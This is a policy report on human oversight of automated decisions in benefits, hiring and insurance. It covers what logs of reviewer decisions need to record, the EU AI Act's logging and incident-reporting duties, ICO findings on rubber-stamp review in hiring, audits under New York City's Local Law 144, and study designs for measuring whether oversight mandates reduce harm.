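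Overall figures can also hide differences between groups. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, where women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. That difference was not significant, but the paper found five disparities when it looked at each stage separately. For example, women's shortlisting rate was about 79% of men's for mid-salary jobs and 76% for full-time ones. A benefits office should likewise compare groups at each stage, from the model's flag to the caseworker's decision and the appeal, because a caseworker who corrects wrong flags more often for Dutch claimants than for migrants could make the results unfair even if the model is fair.

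### What the logs have to contain

An outsider can check this work only if the records contain the necessary evidence. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that even a tamper-proof log may lack the facts needed to settle a legal question. A log might show that user 417 approved a refusal at 14:02, but not whether she had the authority to reject it or whether the payment had already stopped.

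| An outsider's question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Could the caseworker have changed the outcome? | Her authority at that moment, when the output reached her and when the decision took effect |
| What did she have in front of her? | The version of the system, its output and explanation, and the documents she opened |
| Did she form her own view? | Her provisional view, with a time before the output appeared |
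| What did she change? | The system's proposal, her final decision and her reason |
| Was she right? | Any later appeal or re-examination, linked to the original decision |

AESIA also asks for a record of both the system's proposal and the person's final action. Both are needed to calculate even a basic measure such as how often people override the system.

Janssen claims only that such information is necessary. An organisation can enter false information in a well-designed log, and a log can be complete even if the review it records was bad. He has designed an experiment in which expert panels try to answer legal questions from different kinds of log, but has not yet reported results.

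### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace faults and monitor the system. It requires little information about the human reviewer, and the log must identify the people who verified a match only when the system is used for remote biometric identification. A provider of a credit-scoring system could meet Article 12 with a log that does not record how long the loan officer spent on the file.

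Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short for checking whether oversight worked. A woman whose cancer appears 18 months after a clear mammogram may find that the hospital has deleted the record of what the software marked. Data protection law limits how long organisations may keep personal data, but the time people have to appeal or sue is a good reason to keep logs longer.

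Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. If a serious incident occurs, the deployer must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or ten days if someone has died. For medical devices, the duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of harm to health.

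None of these articles requires anyone to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. If that share fell from 70% to 20% at a benefits office, many more claimants would lose money, but no single event would trigger a report. A provider that took Article 72 seriously would ask its customers for override and appeal figures, but the article doesn't list them.

The logging and deployer duties start with the other high-risk rules in late 2027. Until then, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), contracts will largely determine whether the human safeguard works in practice. A buyer can require in the contract the log entries above and a way to plant test cases.

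### Do organisations comply?

The best British evidence comes from hiring, where the legal test of meaningful human involvement is the same as for loans and benefits. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many said that their software only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated ones (Keystone Law, 2026).

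According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the conflict between efficiency and real review was most noticeable when employers rejected applicants. In one example, a company gets about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. If a person spent five minutes on each rejected applicant, it would take 825 hours, much of the time the software was supposed to save.

Employers that thought they were making no automated decisions had also not set up the safeguards the law requires for such decisions. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considered a good basis for those safeguards. The employers took part voluntarily, so they may have been more careful than most. The ICO looked at their processes and did not examine what happened to applicants.

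In government research cited by the ICO, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. The ICO reads this as evidence that practice varies widely. The figures are self-reported, and the recruitment findings suggest that many organisations overrate their own checking.

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most studied disclosure duty for algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under the law, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit or notice is breaking the law or isn't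 covered by it.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 41 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.82. If it also rejects 20 people who didn't state their sex, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.68, if all 20 were women, to 0.98, if all were men.

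The law sets no minimum ratio either, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool. Consumer Reports' *New Research* found that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits, so they are poorly placed to apply pressure. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors called enforcement "ineffective", criticising how the city's enforcement agency handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance. The agency has since gained money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects it to become more aggressive in general.

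The AI Act avoids some of these faults because it has a central database and lets authorities reject a provider's classification. But providers still classify their own systems first, and the Act sets no minimum catch rate, just as the New York law sets no minimum ratio.

### Has an oversight mandate reduced harm?

No published study appears to compare harm before and after a law required human oversight of AI. The New York research measures whether employers published documents, and the ICO's work describes procedures. In 2025, Langer and colleagues listed the effect of oversight requirements as a question for future research. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so a before-and-after comparison is not yet possible for them.

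Tests of oversight could use the design of a study on a different kind of AI law. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) looks at candidates in an American state after its law took effect. It compares them with earlier candidates in the same state to account for lasting differences between states, and with candidates elsewhere in the same year to account for nationwide changes.

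Health insurance would suit this method well because California's ban on refusals by software doesn't reach employers' self-insured plans. Researchers could compare those plans with plans the law covers, before and after the ban began in January 2025. Suppose wrong refusals fell from 12% to 8% in the covered plans and from 12% to 10% in the self-insured ones. The law's estimated effect would be a reduction of two percentage points. If insurers changed their procedures for both kinds of plan at once, the study would understate the effect.

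Specialists would have to judge a random sample of refusals without knowing the date or the type of plan. Appeals are a poor substitute for this review, because a new law may itself encourage people to appeal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect, the researchers would need about 7,300 refusals in each of the four groups, or more than 29,000 in all. The work of reviewing that many may help explain why nobody seems to have done it. Detecting a four-point effect would take only about a quarter as many.

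The EU will be harder to study because the rules for Annex III uses take effect everywhere on the same day. Comparing new systems with the older exempt ones would be misleading, since they differ in age and quality as well as legal duties. A national authority could instead choose at random which benefits offices to inspect first and compare them with the offices still waiting. It would also need a sample of decisions from before December 2027, with enough of each case file for a specialist to judge the decision. Offices would have to start keeping those records now.
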